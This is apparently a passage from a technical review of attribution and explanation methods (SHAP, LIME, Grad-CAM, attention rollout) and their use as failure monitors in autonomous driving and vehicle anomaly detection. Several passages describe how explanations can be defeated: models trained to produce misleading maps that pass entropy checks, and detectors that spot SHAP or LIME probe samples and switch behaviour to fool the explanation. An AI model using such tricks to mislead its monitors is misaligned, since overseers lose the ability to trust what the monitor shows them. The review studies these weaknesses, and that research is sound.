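Hiding only the marking in the full scene reduces braking by 2.0, and hiding only the vehicle reduces it by 3.6. These reductions add up to 5.6, more than the 4.0 to be explained, because both include the braking that occurs only when the marking and the vehicle are visible together.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this double counting. They add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each input contributes. If the marking comes first, it adds 0.4 and the vehicle then adds 3.6. If the vehicle comes first, it adds 2.0 and the marking then adds 2.0. The scores are

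marking: (0.4 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.2

vehicle: (3.6 + 2.0) / 2 = 2.8

and they sum to exactly 4.0. For n inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the size of the set. With n regions there are 2ⁿ sets, so an image cut into 50 regions would need about 10¹⁵ runs of the model. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate these values more cheaply. One of them, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted regression to the results.

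LIME also fits a regression. It cuts the image into patches of similar colour, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear formula that approximates the model near this one image. With equal weight on all four rows of the table, the best formula is

braking ≈ −0.4 + 1.2 × marking + 2.8 × vehicle

where each input is 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. The weights happen to equal the Shapley values here, but the formula predicts 3.6 for the full scene instead of 4.0, since a linear formula can't express the way the two inputs combine. LIME normally gives more weight to samples that resemble the original image, so on real images the two methods usually differ.

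RISE, run once on each row, scores the marking (0.4 + 4.0) / 2 = 2.2 and the vehicle (2.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 3.0. Every method ranks the vehicle first, but its share of the total is 70% with Shapley values, 64% when hiding one input at a time, and 58% with RISE. A monitor that measures how concentrated a map is would therefore need a separate threshold for each method.

### Why driving is harder than labelling photographs

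For a classifier, F is the score for a label. A planner produces a path instead, so F must be chosen. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance between the path planned from the masked images and the original path. This suits masking methods, such as the region search the paper introduces for planners, but not gradient methods, because the distance is at its minimum of zero at the original image and has no useful slope there. A gradient method needs another number, such as the steering angle or the sideways position of the path's last point, and each choice can give a different attribution map.

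A steering angle can also be positive or negative. If positive means right, Grad-CAM hides whatever pushes the prediction left, because it keeps only positive values. On a straight road, the angle may be near zero because strong influences from both sides cancel out, which makes the map hard to interpret.

The planners that Yang and colleagues studied take images from six cameras. An object at the edge of one view may also appear in the next, so hiding it in one image may change the plan very little. Similarly, if the planner carries information over from earlier frames, hiding a cyclist in the latest frame may not remove the cyclist from the planner's latent representation. *READ* (2026), which deals with video models, therefore ranks whole frames, patches within each frame, and all patches from all frames together. Many planners also receive the ego state, which is the car's own speed and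 turning rate, and an attribution map over the camera images cannot show how much a plan depended on it.

Masking also requires filler to replace the hidden pixels. Filler that looks empty to a person, such as a grey rectangle, can still affect a network's output. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers on pictures made only of filler, and the networks confidently named an object for most kinds of filler. A planner might likewise brake for a black rectangle in the road, and the map would then show the braking as an effect of the hidden region, when the mask caused it.

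Realistic filler can put back the evidence it was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A program that repaints the hidden background paints more snow, so the classifier can still use it. Similarly, if the program painted in a plausible new kerb, the method could fail to show that a planner follows the kerb instead of the lane markings.

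### Insertion and deletion tests

Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. An insertion test starts from an image of pure filler and restores the regions from the highest score to the lowest. A deletion test starts from the full image and removes them in the same order. Both tests record the output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should rise early under insertion and fall early under deletion. Researchers usually summarise each test by the area under its output curve, which is the average output over all the steps, and many studies report the insertion area minus the deletion area.

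The braking example has two steps. If a map ranks the vehicle first, inserting in that order restores 2.0 and then 4.0 of braking, or 50% and 100%, for an insertion area of 0.75. Deleting in the same order leaves 0.4 and then 0, for a deletion area of 0.05. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, or 0.70. A map that ranks the marking first scores 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, ran this test with nine methods on four image classifiers. The plain gradient averaged 0.29, a gradient version of SHAP 0.34, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) 0.39 and RISE 0.42. Their method, Ra-NEM, reached 0.49. It trains a second network to predict the attribution map directly. Ra-NEM took 4 milliseconds per image, compared with 13 seconds for RISE.

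That speed would suit a monitor, but there are two reasons to trust the score less. The researchers trained Ra-NEM to maximise the same areas that the test measures, although it also did best on a related measure, the smallest share of the image that must change before the label changes. The second network also predicts a map instead of testing each image, so it sometimes highlights the wrong part of the image. For a monitor, such mistakes would matter most in unfamiliar scenes, where a network trained on ordinary images is least reliable.

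The test results depend on the filler used for removed pixels. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on one classifier using 11 kinds of filler, and the deletion ranking changed greatly with the filler. They proved that this happens even for a linear model, F = Σ wᵢxᵢ. If the filler is zero, removing pixel i changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best map multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. If the filler adds random noise, the change depends on wᵢ alone, so the plain gradient is best. Both maps describe the model correctly, but they measure its response to different changes in the input.

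The insertion ranking was much steadier because about 80% of the insertion score came from images so full of filler that they looked nothing like the network's training data. This is troubling because it means the test mostly rewards maps that quickly make the image look normal again. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion and deletion ranked methods differently, with insertion favouring broader maps.

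Møller and colleagues report more stable rankings. With each of the three fillers they tried on one network, Ra-NEM came first, RISE second and integrated gradients last. But they compared only three methods, whose scores were mostly far apart, and used the combined insertion and deletion score. Changing the filler may not affect the order of methods with very different scores, even if it reorders those with similar scores.

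Faithfulness Correlation, another common test, appears to measure almost nothing as researchers usually run it. The test hides random sets of pixels and checks whether sets with higher total attribution cause larger drops in the output. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, every method scored between −0.07 and 0.09 on every network, while scores for individual images varied by about 0.23. Each run hid only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, so the output may not have changed enough to measure. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings.

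### Results from one network may not hold for another

The same benchmark ranked methods on eight networks by how often the highest-scored pixel fell inside a box around the object. The rankings differed considerably between networks, with an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM passed the test on 98% of images with an older convolutional network, which builds up patterns from small neighbourhoods of pixels. On EfficientViT-B2, a newer and more efficient design, it passed on 55%, compared with 61% for random points.

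The box test measures whether an attribution map highlights an object's location, which may not be what the model relied on. If a planner tracked the car ahead by its shadow, a faithful map would highlight the shadow instead of the car and fail the test. Still, if a method scores worse than random points on a network that recognises objects well, it probably doesn't show what that network relies on.

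An attribution method can fail without any visible sign in its maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a network, dividing the output among the units of each earlier layer and keeping the total constant, so the final scores should sum to the output. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, applied an existing version to five networks that shrink the image in stages. The total either fell to zero deep inside the network or grew several times over. The maps still highlighted the right objects, because even a map that sums to zero has a highest point. The researchers tested 14 methods on 10 networks and found no earlier method reliable across all the designs. Their own version restored the correct totals, though it needs new rules for some kinds of network. A team building a monitor would therefore have to repeat such tests on its own planner, and again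 after a major redesign.

### Scrambling the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a different test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on what the trained network learned. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with maps from a normally trained one.

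Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without learning. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its scores became random almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers, so a viewer could have mistaken the picture for a real explanation.

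*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later argued that some of the test's results may reflect the chosen tasks more than the methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the weight test on 565 photographs and compared the maps by how they rank the pixels and by the edges they contain. Its results for VGG-16, a convolutional network, are below. A value near 0 means that the map changed completely.

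| Method | Similarity of pixel ranking | Similarity of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 |

KernelSHAP and LIME score patches of similar colour, and the borders of these patches come from the image, whatever the network has learned. This explains why both methods appear to fail on edges. Their pixel rankings did change, especially KernelSHAP's. If a monitor computed a number from the shape of such a map, that number would depend partly on the scene instead of the model.

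Outright failures still occur. When *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of the same kind of network, the maps from one relevance method, SplitLRP, barely changed, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) tested a system closer to driving, an object detector with several cameras. It reports that the maps became meaningless when the detector's weights were random, which counts as a pass, but this judgement was based on looking at example maps.

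Passing the test does not show that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still show the wrong parts of the image as important. The plain gradient did best in the table, but it had the lowest faithfulness score of the nine methods that Møller and colleagues compared.

### Attention weights and attribution scores

Many recent driving models are transformers, which cut an image into patches and let each patch draw information from the others. An attention weight is the share that one patch draws from another at a given layer. The network already computes these weights, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation, and they are easy to draw over an image. But they describe a step inside the network and don't measure a patch's effect on the output, as an attribution score does. A patch may receive a large weight even if later layers don't use the information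 it contributes.

Some papers on driving call any heat map an attention map, which makes the terms easy to confuse. Yang and colleagues criticise ThirdEye, the monitor that scores such maps, because attention may not show what a decision was based on. But Grewal and colleagues tested ThirdEye on DAVE-2, a convolutional steering network with no attention weights. The criticism is stronger for transformer planners, where the attention inside one component may have little connection to locations in the image.

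*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, reviews the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output, which began with models that classify text. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient scores, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same output. If so, the original weights could hardly be the reason for that output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a decision can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that the alternative weights were chosen separately for each example and did not come from a trained model.

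For images, the usual way to combine the weights is attention rollout. It starts with R₀ = I, the identity matrix, and computes for each layer L

R_L = ½ (A_L + I) R_(L−1)

where A_L holds the layer's attention weights. Adding I accounts for the information that each patch passes on directly to the next layer. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the method rests on experience and has no theoretical justification. It also ignores what the output is, so the map would be the same for "brake" as for "steer left".

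Faithfulness tests indicate that attention carries some information about what a model used, but less than the best attribution methods provide. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed patches one by one from photographs and found that attention rollout scored 0.27 for faithfulness, compared with 0.37 and 0.38 for two methods that also use gradients. The gap was wider in simpler tasks with two classes, where rollout scored 0.15 and the other two scored 0.43 and 0.46. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. On its insertion test, rollout did better than three dedicated attribution methods, about as well as a fourth and worse than three others.

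*Tracing the Evidence* also compared attribution maps for right and wrong answers. Rollout's insertion score was 0.54 when the model was right and 0.53 when it was wrong, and the best method scored 0.60 and 0.59. On this evidence, maps are about as faithful when the model is wrong as when it is right. To flag mistakes, a monitor would still have to find something in the maps that distinguishes them from right answers.

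### Changing the map without changing the output

Attribution maps can be even less stable than the pixel derivatives that swung between identical-looking images. Researchers have designed small changes to an image that move the highlighted area without changing the model's answer. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small hostile changes to its input, doesn't necessarily help. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that such training usually made maps sparser and steadier overall, but could make them less steady under changes that preserved the prediction. Smoothing the network's feature maps during training reduced this instability.

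A developer can also train the model itself so that its activation maps are misleading. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes networks trained so that their maps highlight the edges of the image instead of the evidence. The false maps were designed to have an entropy of 3.35. Entropy measures how spread out the highlighting is, and earlier work had found an average of 3.35 in some models trained to focus on relevant areas. A monitor that checked only whether a map was unusually concentrated or scattered might not flag these maps.

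Masking methods such as LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, and the survey lists both among the methods that can be fooled. They send the model images with pieces missing, which look unlike real ones. A model could detect those images and respond to them harmlessly, while relying on something quite different on the road.

A monitor that uses attribution maps can therefore raise a false alarm if sensor noise changes the map but not the planned path. It can also miss a problem if the map looks normal while the model relies on the wrong thing. Deliberately misleading maps may be unlikely when one company builds both the planner and the monitor, but they are a real concern if a regulator accepts attribution maps as evidence of safety.

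One safeguard is to compute maps for several slightly altered copies of each frame and ignore changes that don't persist, which takes several times as much computation. Even then, a lasting change in the map with no change in the path may mean that the planner is relying on different evidence but still driving correctly. For example, it may switch from the left lane marking to the right one because a truck has blocked its view.

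## What does an explanation add to an anomaly alarm?

When a detector has raised the alarm, an explanation affects only what people do next: whether a driver takes the wheel, whether a remote operator stops the car, or which part an engineer repairs. Several systems that explain alarms in this way add SHAP or LIME scores to detectors whose input is a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, instead of camera images.

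### Explaining why a message looks false

Cars can broadcast their position and speed to nearby cars by radio, forming a vehicular ad hoc network. An attacker who sends false positions could make other cars brake for a vehicle that isn't there. *XAI-ADS* (Nazat, Li and Abdallah, 2024) presents a framework that detects such attacks and explains each detection.

The framework uses two datasets. VeReMi (Vehicular Reference Misbehavior) contains message logs from simulated traffic, including some from attackers. Six numbers describe each message: the sender's position and speed along three axes. The other dataset, Sensor, has ten values per car. Despite the name, most are checks on messages, such as whether they have the right format and arrive in the right order. The rest include the car's speed, its lane alignment and its headway, the time gap to the vehicle in front.

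XAI-ADS first trains six classifiers to separate normal from anomalous cars: a decision tree, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), AdaBoost (a weighted vote of simpler classifiers), a nearest-neighbour method, a support vector machine or SVM (which draws a boundary between the two classes) and a neural network. SHAP and LIME then score the features, both for individual predictions and for the whole dataset. The framework ranks the features in two ways, one using SHAP alone and the other also using the six classifiers' accuracy, and keeps the best. Finally, it trains three other classifiers on the selected features to test whether the selection is useful beyond the models that produced it.

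In a poster on the results, Nazat, Li and Abdallah report that AdaBoost and the random forest did best on VeReMi, and that most classifiers relied mainly on the x-coordinate of the sender's position. The new rankings did particularly well against six established feature-selection methods when used with the decision tree and AdaBoost.

These explanations show why the detector classified the data as it did, not why the driving model made a decision. Suppose a car brakes because a false message reports a stopped vehicle ahead. SHAP can show that the x-coordinate led the detector to flag the message, but not why the planner braked or whether it would have braked without the message.

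The x-coordinate is puzzling even as a reason to distrust a message. A coordinate is false only if the sender is somewhere else, which a detector could infer by comparing the coordinate with earlier messages or with the car's own sensors. A classifier that relies on the coordinate alone may have learned where the attackers happened to drive on the simulated map. The explanation would give an engineer good reason to test the detector on a different map, which seems a more valuable use of it than reassuring a driver.

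Combining several explanation methods adds little to detection. In *XAI-based Feature Ensemble for Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Nazat and Abdallah (2024) applied SHAP, LIME and DALEX to the same six kinds of classifier and kept the features that appeared most often among the top scores. A new classifier trained on these features reached up to 82% accuracy on each dataset. The researchers describe the combined selection as on par with the single methods, and better in some cases.

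### Some of the detectors hardly worked

Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah (2024) give detailed figures for the six kinds of classifier on both datasets in *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*. On VeReMi, the random forest reached 80% accuracy. AdaBoost reached 87% when it combined decision stumps, which compare one feature with one threshold. The neural network and the SVM never got above 67%.

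The SVM's 67% accuracy is no better than a program would get by calling every message normal, since 664,131 of the 993,834 messages in VeReMi are normal. Such a program would also match the SVM's recall of 1.00 and precision of 0.67 if the researchers treated normal messages as the class to be found, so the SVM apparently detected no attacks.

On the Sensor dataset, AdaBoost with decision stumps scored 1.00 on every measure. But the dataset comes with a normal range for each value, such as 0.3 to 0.95 seconds for headway, and a car outside the range can be classified as anomalous. Decision stumps are well suited to learning limits like these. If the model did learn them, "headway 1.4 seconds, limit 0.95" would be a complete explanation of an alarm, and SHAP would not be needed to produce it.

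### Six tests of SHAP and LIME

The main purpose of the study was to compare the explanations themselves, using six measures.

| Measure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Remove the top-ranked features and see how far the detector's accuracy falls | On VeReMi, to about 68% with SHAP's ranking; with LIME's, to 67%, except for the random forest (75%) |
| Sparsity | Measure how few features receive high scores | SHAP more concentrated for all six detectors on VeReMi and four of six on Sensor |
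| Stability | Repeat the explanation and compare the top features | SHAP more consistent on average on both datasets |
| Efficiency | Time the explanations | LIME usually faster, especially on large batches |
| Robustness | Build a detector designed to mislead the explanation | Both methods misled, LIME somewhat less easily |
| Completeness | Change the top five features and see whether the verdict changes | It changed for 80% to 100% of samples |

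The researchers gave each method a point for every measure it passed. SHAP scored three points, for descriptive accuracy, sparsity and stability, and LIME scored two, for efficiency and robustness. Neither method passed the completeness measure.

The SVM results are a reason to be wary of such totals. On VeReMi, SHAP's explanations of the SVM had the highest sparsity, 0.95, and perfect stability. Yet the SVM apparently classified everything as normal, and removing its four most important features left its accuracy unchanged. A detector that always gives the same output can easily have short and consistent explanations. Sparsity and stability are therefore of little use for judging an explanation unless the detector works.

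The completeness test was also easy to pass on VeReMi. Each message has only six features, so changing five of them replaces nearly the whole message. That would probably change the verdict in most cases, whichever features the explanation had ranked highest.

Low stability is a more practical problem, because an operator who asks twice why an alarm sounded could get two different answers. When the researchers repeatedly used LIME to explain the nearest-neighbour detector's result for one Sensor sample, only one of the top five features stayed the same. Picking five of the ten features at random three times would also leave about one in common. With SHAP, all five stayed the same for that detector, but only two did for the decision tree and the random forest.

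Explaining 50,000 verdicts of the random forest on VeReMi took SHAP 13,257 minutes, or about nine days, and LIME 132 minutes. SHAP averaged about 16 seconds per verdict, but in batches of 500 it took only 0.2 seconds, slightly less than LIME. On large batches, SHAP's total time grew roughly with the square of the batch size, which suggests that it compared each sample with the whole batch. A monitor in a car could use a small, fixed set of comparison samples, so the nine-day total is a poor guide to the delay on the road.

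For the robustness test, the researchers built a detector that relied on the x-coordinate for real messages but switched to a meaningless extra column when it recognised an artificial sample created by SHAP or LIME. SHAP then ranked the meaningless column as the main reason for a verdict on a real message. In a similar example, LIME wrongly ranked the y-coordinate first. The attack did not fully hide the x-coordinate, which often still ranked second or third in repeated tests. Its success also depended on how accurately the detector recognised artificial samples, and fooling LIME required greater accuracy than fooling SHAP.

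### Using the reconstruction error as the explanation

An autoencoder can explain an alarm with less computation. It rebuilds every input value, so its reconstruction errors already show which values it rebuilt badly. *A Real-time Explainable Anomaly Detection System for Connected Vehicles* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Chacko, 2022) uses this method in REXAD, a monitor for the network that connects a car's internal computers. An attacker who gets into this network can change the signals that control the car.

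REXAD monitors speed, steering and the distance to the right side of the road in sequences of ten time steps. The researchers trained it on nearly 12 hours of simulated driving without attacks. They set the alarm threshold so that 99% of the errors on this normal driving fell below it, and also gave each signal its own threshold. When the average error triggers an alarm, REXAD reports how far each signal's error exceeds that signal's threshold. The table below uses the real thresholds with invented errors.

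| Signal | Error | Threshold | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.0150 | 0.0053 | 0.0097 |
| Steering | 0.0100 | 0.0174 | none |
| Distance to right side | 0.0210 | 0.0200 | 0.0010 |
| Average | 0.0153 | 0.0139 | alarm |

The distance has the largest error, but REXAD normally rebuilds distance less accurately than speed. Relative to the thresholds, speed is the better explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues tested REXAD on 16 simulated attacks. Some made the steering signal jump to a fixed value, some made it drift there slowly, and in others the attacker took over the driving. REXAD eventually detected all 16, with an average AUROC of 0.95, and responded within 8 milliseconds. It only raises alarms, and 13 of the attacks ended with the car crashing or leaving the road. In one slow attack, REXAD missed the first 38 altered signals, then raised the alarm 76 signals before the car left the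 road.

For that attack, both steering and the distance to the side of the road had high errors. The attacker had changed only the steering, and the distance was unusual because the car was drifting. The explanation therefore included the cause and one of its effects without distinguishing them. The experiment is also a limited test of the explanations because all 16 attacks targeted steering, so a program that always named steering would have been right every time.

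Oliveira, Vismari and colleagues (2021), in *A new interpretable unsupervised anomaly detection method based on residual explanation*, developed the same idea for industrial systems with many more signals. Their method, RXP, explains an alarm by analysing the differences between the original values and the rebuilt ones (the residuals). It always gives the same explanation for the same input, whereas kernel SHAP depends on a random sample of feature combinations and slows down as the number of signals grows. RXP outperformed SHAP in an experiment with data from a heavy-haul railway.

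Oliveira and colleagues argue that gradient methods cannot explain these alarms because the error calculation and the threshold lie outside the neural network. This objection seems too strong, because the squared error is a smooth function of the input and engineers can calculate its gradient too, although the final yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient. The better argument for residuals is that they take almost no computation.

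Residuals have a weakness that more computation would not fix. All the signals pass through the same short code, so one corrupted signal can spoil the reconstruction of the others. The largest residual may then belong to a healthy signal.

### Finding the faulty part

An engineer or a backup system usually needs to identify which component has failed, and a list of unusual values may not reveal it. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) presents a fault identification framework based on diagnostic tests. Some tests compare two modules, for example the obstacles found by lidar with those found by camera. Others check one module against a requirement, such as whether the software that estimates the car's motion from camera images is tracking enough points. A diagnostic graph links each test to the modules and outputs it covers, and an algorithm uses the pattern of passed and failed tests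 to infer which modules and outputs are faulty.

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each report the distance to the nearest obstacle. The lidar and radar agree, but the camera disagrees with both. A camera fault explains this pattern, but a lidar fault alone would not explain why the camera and radar disagree. The car could then ignore the camera and slow down. No ranking of pixels or coordinates would justify that response as clearly.

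With only two sensors, the same reasoning fails, as it did in the Volkswagen that stopped for a picture of a car. A third sensor helps only if faults are mostly independent. If the lidar and the radar both miss a pedestrian that the camera detects, the test results are the same as for a camera fault, and the algorithm may wrongly identify the camera as faulty.

An end-to-end planner has few module outputs to compare, so the method could still identify a failed camera but would have trouble locating a mistake inside the network.

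### Warnings in words

A driver is unlikely to learn much from a reconstruction error or a SHAP score. *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) therefore presents LKAlert, which aims to warn the driver in plain language one to three seconds before a car's lane-keeping assistance fails. The paper defines failure as either the system switching itself off or the car straying far from the centre of its lane.

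Lane-keeping software in commercial cars is proprietary, so LKAlert cannot access it and instead uses images from a dashboard camera and data from the car's internal network. A separate program, LaneNet, marks lane lines as a stand-in for what the car's own software might detect. Wang and Zhou avoided the best available lane detector because many of the cars dated from 2019 to 2022, and a newer program would have overstated their abilities. A vision-language model with seven billion parameters then answers yes or no and gives a reason, such as a sharp curve ahead. The researchers trained the model on examples with reasons written by people.

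LKAlert's test set had 1,000 samples, 456 of which called for a warning. Its accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 54.4% for always answering no. Precision was 78%, but recall was only 47%, so it missed more than half of the cases that called for a warning. In a smaller version of the model, adding lane markings from LaneNet raised accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.9% and cut the speed by more than half.

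The published figures imply about 60 false warnings among the 544 normal samples, a false positive rate of 11%. If one moment in 100 on the road preceded a failure, only about 4% of the warnings would be correct. LKAlert makes about two predictions per second on a powerful desktop graphics card, so it would give a false warning about every five seconds on average, unless engineers required several warnings in a row before alerting the driver.

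The explanations scored 71.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that a text shares, in order, with a reference text. This shows that LKAlert learned to write much as the annotators did, but it is weak evidence that the reasons were right. "Sharp curve to the left ahead" and "sharp curve to the right ahead" share five of six words and would score 83 against each other, although one would direct the driver's attention the wrong way.

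A reason can also be faithful in two separate senses. It can describe why LKAlert gave the warning, or why the lane-keeping system would fail. LKAlert writes its yes or no before the reason, so the written reason cannot have influenced the answer. The annotators couldn't see inside the lane-keeping system either, and inferred the cause of failure from the road and the car's behaviour. A faded lane marking is a plausible cause, but the software may have failed for some other reason.

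### Do explanations help people judge alarms?

The argument for attaching explanations to alarms is largely that they help people. Nazat and colleagues want explanations to build trust between human operators and the detector, and Wang and Zhou want them to improve drivers' awareness and response. But none of the six measures applied to SHAP and LIME involves a person judging an alarm. LKAlert's tests used only recorded driving, and Wang and Zhou say that user studies are still needed to measure its effect on awareness, trust and response. So these results can't show whether explanations lead to faster or better decisions.

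More trust is not necessarily an improvement. Suppose an operator receives 100 alarms, of which 25 are right, the same precision as the invented monitor in the first section. Without explanations, the operator accepts 60% of the alarms, whether right or wrong. With explanations, the operator finds the alarms more convincing and accepts 80%.

| | Right alarms accepted | Wrong alarms rejected | Correct decisions |
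|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| With explanations | 20 | 15 | 35 |

The operator would catch five more real problems but also act on 15 more false alarms, making 10 fewer correct decisions overall, even though a survey would show that trust had risen. This trade-off could be worthwhile if each response were a gentle slowdown, but dangerous if it were an emergency stop on a motorway.

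LKAlert is trained to give a reason with every warning, so its false alarms can come with convincing reasons too. For example, it might give "faded lane marking" as the reason when the marking is faded but the lane-keeping system is still working well. The driver could see the faded marking and wrongly conclude that the warning was right.

The value of an explanation also depends on how much time its reader has. A 20-word warning takes about five seconds to read at 240 words per minute, but LKAlert is designed to give the driver at most three seconds. A tone or a vibration in the steering wheel would serve the driver better, perhaps with one or two spoken words. A remote operator whose car has already stopped has time for a sentence and a marked camera image. An engineer can spend hours on a recording, regenerate an unstable explanation many times and check it against the raw data. Engineers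 are therefore the most likely to benefit from slow, variable methods such as SHAP and LIME.

A convincing user study would include both correct and false alarms, and would measure speed and correct decisions separately from trust. It would also need a group that receives plausible explanations taken from other alarms. If that group did as well as the group with real explanations, the benefit would come from having an explanation on the screen, not from its content.

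## Do unusual attribution maps give warning before a lane-keeping or sign-recognition model fails?

A misleading explanation matters more when the monitor's alarm depends on the attribution map. Much of the early research on such monitors involved two simple kinds of network, those that steer a car along its lane and those that identify traffic signs.

### Predicting steering errors from maps

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained one network to predict the errors of another. The driving network was PilotNet, an NVIDIA design that, like DAVE-2, predicts a steering angle from a front-camera image. The researchers trained it on 54,000 frames and computed a saliency map for each frame with a method called VisualBackProp. A second network of the same design received the maps instead of the images and learned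 to predict the size of PilotNet's steering error. The researchers used a weakly trained PilotNet to produce the maps, because an accurate one would have made few large errors for the second network to learn from.

The researchers counted a steering error of more than five degrees as unsafe. To test whether the maps were useful, they also trained a predictor on the camera images themselves.

| Steering-wheel angle | Unsafe errors caught using maps | Unsafe errors caught using camera images |
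|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps more than doubled the share of errors caught on gentle curves but made no difference on the sharpest turns. Mohseni and colleagues call these results preliminary. They do not report false alarms, which matters because a predictor that flagged every frame would have caught every error.

Some of the errors may also have had little to do with which parts of the image PilotNet relied on. PilotNet did badly at intersections, possibly because it had no route information to indicate which way the driver meant to turn. A predictor could learn that intersections are risky without detecting any fault in PilotNet's use of the image. VisualBackProp is also a weak test of the theory behind such monitors, because it combines the patterns that the convolutional layers found in the image but does not measure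 how those patterns affected the steering angle.

### Comparing the maps of traffic signs

Traffic signs are better suited to a simple comparison of attribution maps, because every sign of a given type has the same layout. *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF* (Hacker and Seewig, 2023) uses such a comparison to monitor sign recognition. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is a standard for hazards that arise even when no part is broken.) According to the systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), engineers first store a typical map for each type of sign. While the car is driving, the monitor makes a new map by occlusion, hiding parts of the image in turn, and measures its Euclidean distance from the stored map.

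Suppose the stored map for a 60 km/h sign gives scores of 0.5 to the "6", 0.3 to the "0" and 0.2 to the border. If the classifier reads a new sign as 60 km/h but its scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the distance is

√(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.75

This suggests that the classifier recognised the sign by its border, which many speed-limit signs share. Hacker and Seewig report that their monitor outperformed existing ones, but the map comparison was only one of its several mechanisms, so the result does not show how much the maps contributed.

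*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) developed the idea for image classifiers in general. It compares the concepts a network used for one prediction, found in its latent representation, with typical patterns for the class. Concepts are less tied to exact positions in the image, which could help with objects that vary more than road signs. The paper uses the method to find unusual inputs and misleading cues in the training data, but does not test whether it can warn of failures in driving models.

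Attribution performed poorly in a more recent test on traffic signs. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 types of sign. The classifier identified 90% of the test signs correctly. The researchers then made small, deliberate changes to the pixels, which fooled it more than 80% of the time at moderate strength. To detect these changes, they used NoiseCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM. It compares each pattern's importance across the whole image with its importance at each point, on the theory that manipulation makes the two diverge.

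NoiseCAM's AUROC was 0.52 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. A simple monitor based on the classifier's confidence in its answer scored 0.78 to 0.83. The confidence monitor caught over 90% of the manipulated signs, although the published figures imply that it also flagged more than half of the unmanipulated ones. NoiseCAM's recall fell from 45% to 32% as the attacks became more effective, whereas a safety monitor should do better against more effective attacks.

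The signs were only 32 pixels wide, so the maps could show little detail. Pan and colleagues note that NoiseCAM had done better on larger photographs. Results also varied by sign. Under the strongest attack, AUROC was above 0.7 for the 60 km/h limit but about 0.35 or lower for "road work" and "keep left". The study is evidence against one attribution method under deliberate attack. Natural errors, such as those caused by dirt or glare, could affect maps differently.

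### How ThirdEye turns a map into an alarm

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed test of attribution as a warning signal for steering. Its monitor learns what attribution maps look like during normal driving and raises an alarm when they look different. Unlike the predictor that Mohseni and colleagues trained, it needs no examples of errors.

ThirdEye computes SmoothGrad maps of the DAVE-2 steering network from 20 noisy copies of each image. The paper calls these "attention maps", although they are gradients. In its opening example, the map of a normal scene highlights the lanes, and the map from a few seconds before the car leaves the road also highlights much of the background.

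The researchers tried three ways of reducing a map to one number. The simplest is the average of all its values:

average = (1 / WHC) Σ hₜ

where hₜ is the map for the current frame, W, H and C are its width, height and number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every value. The next score measures the change since the previous frame:

change = (1 / WHC) Σ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)

The third is SelfOracle's reconstruction error, computed on maps instead of camera images.

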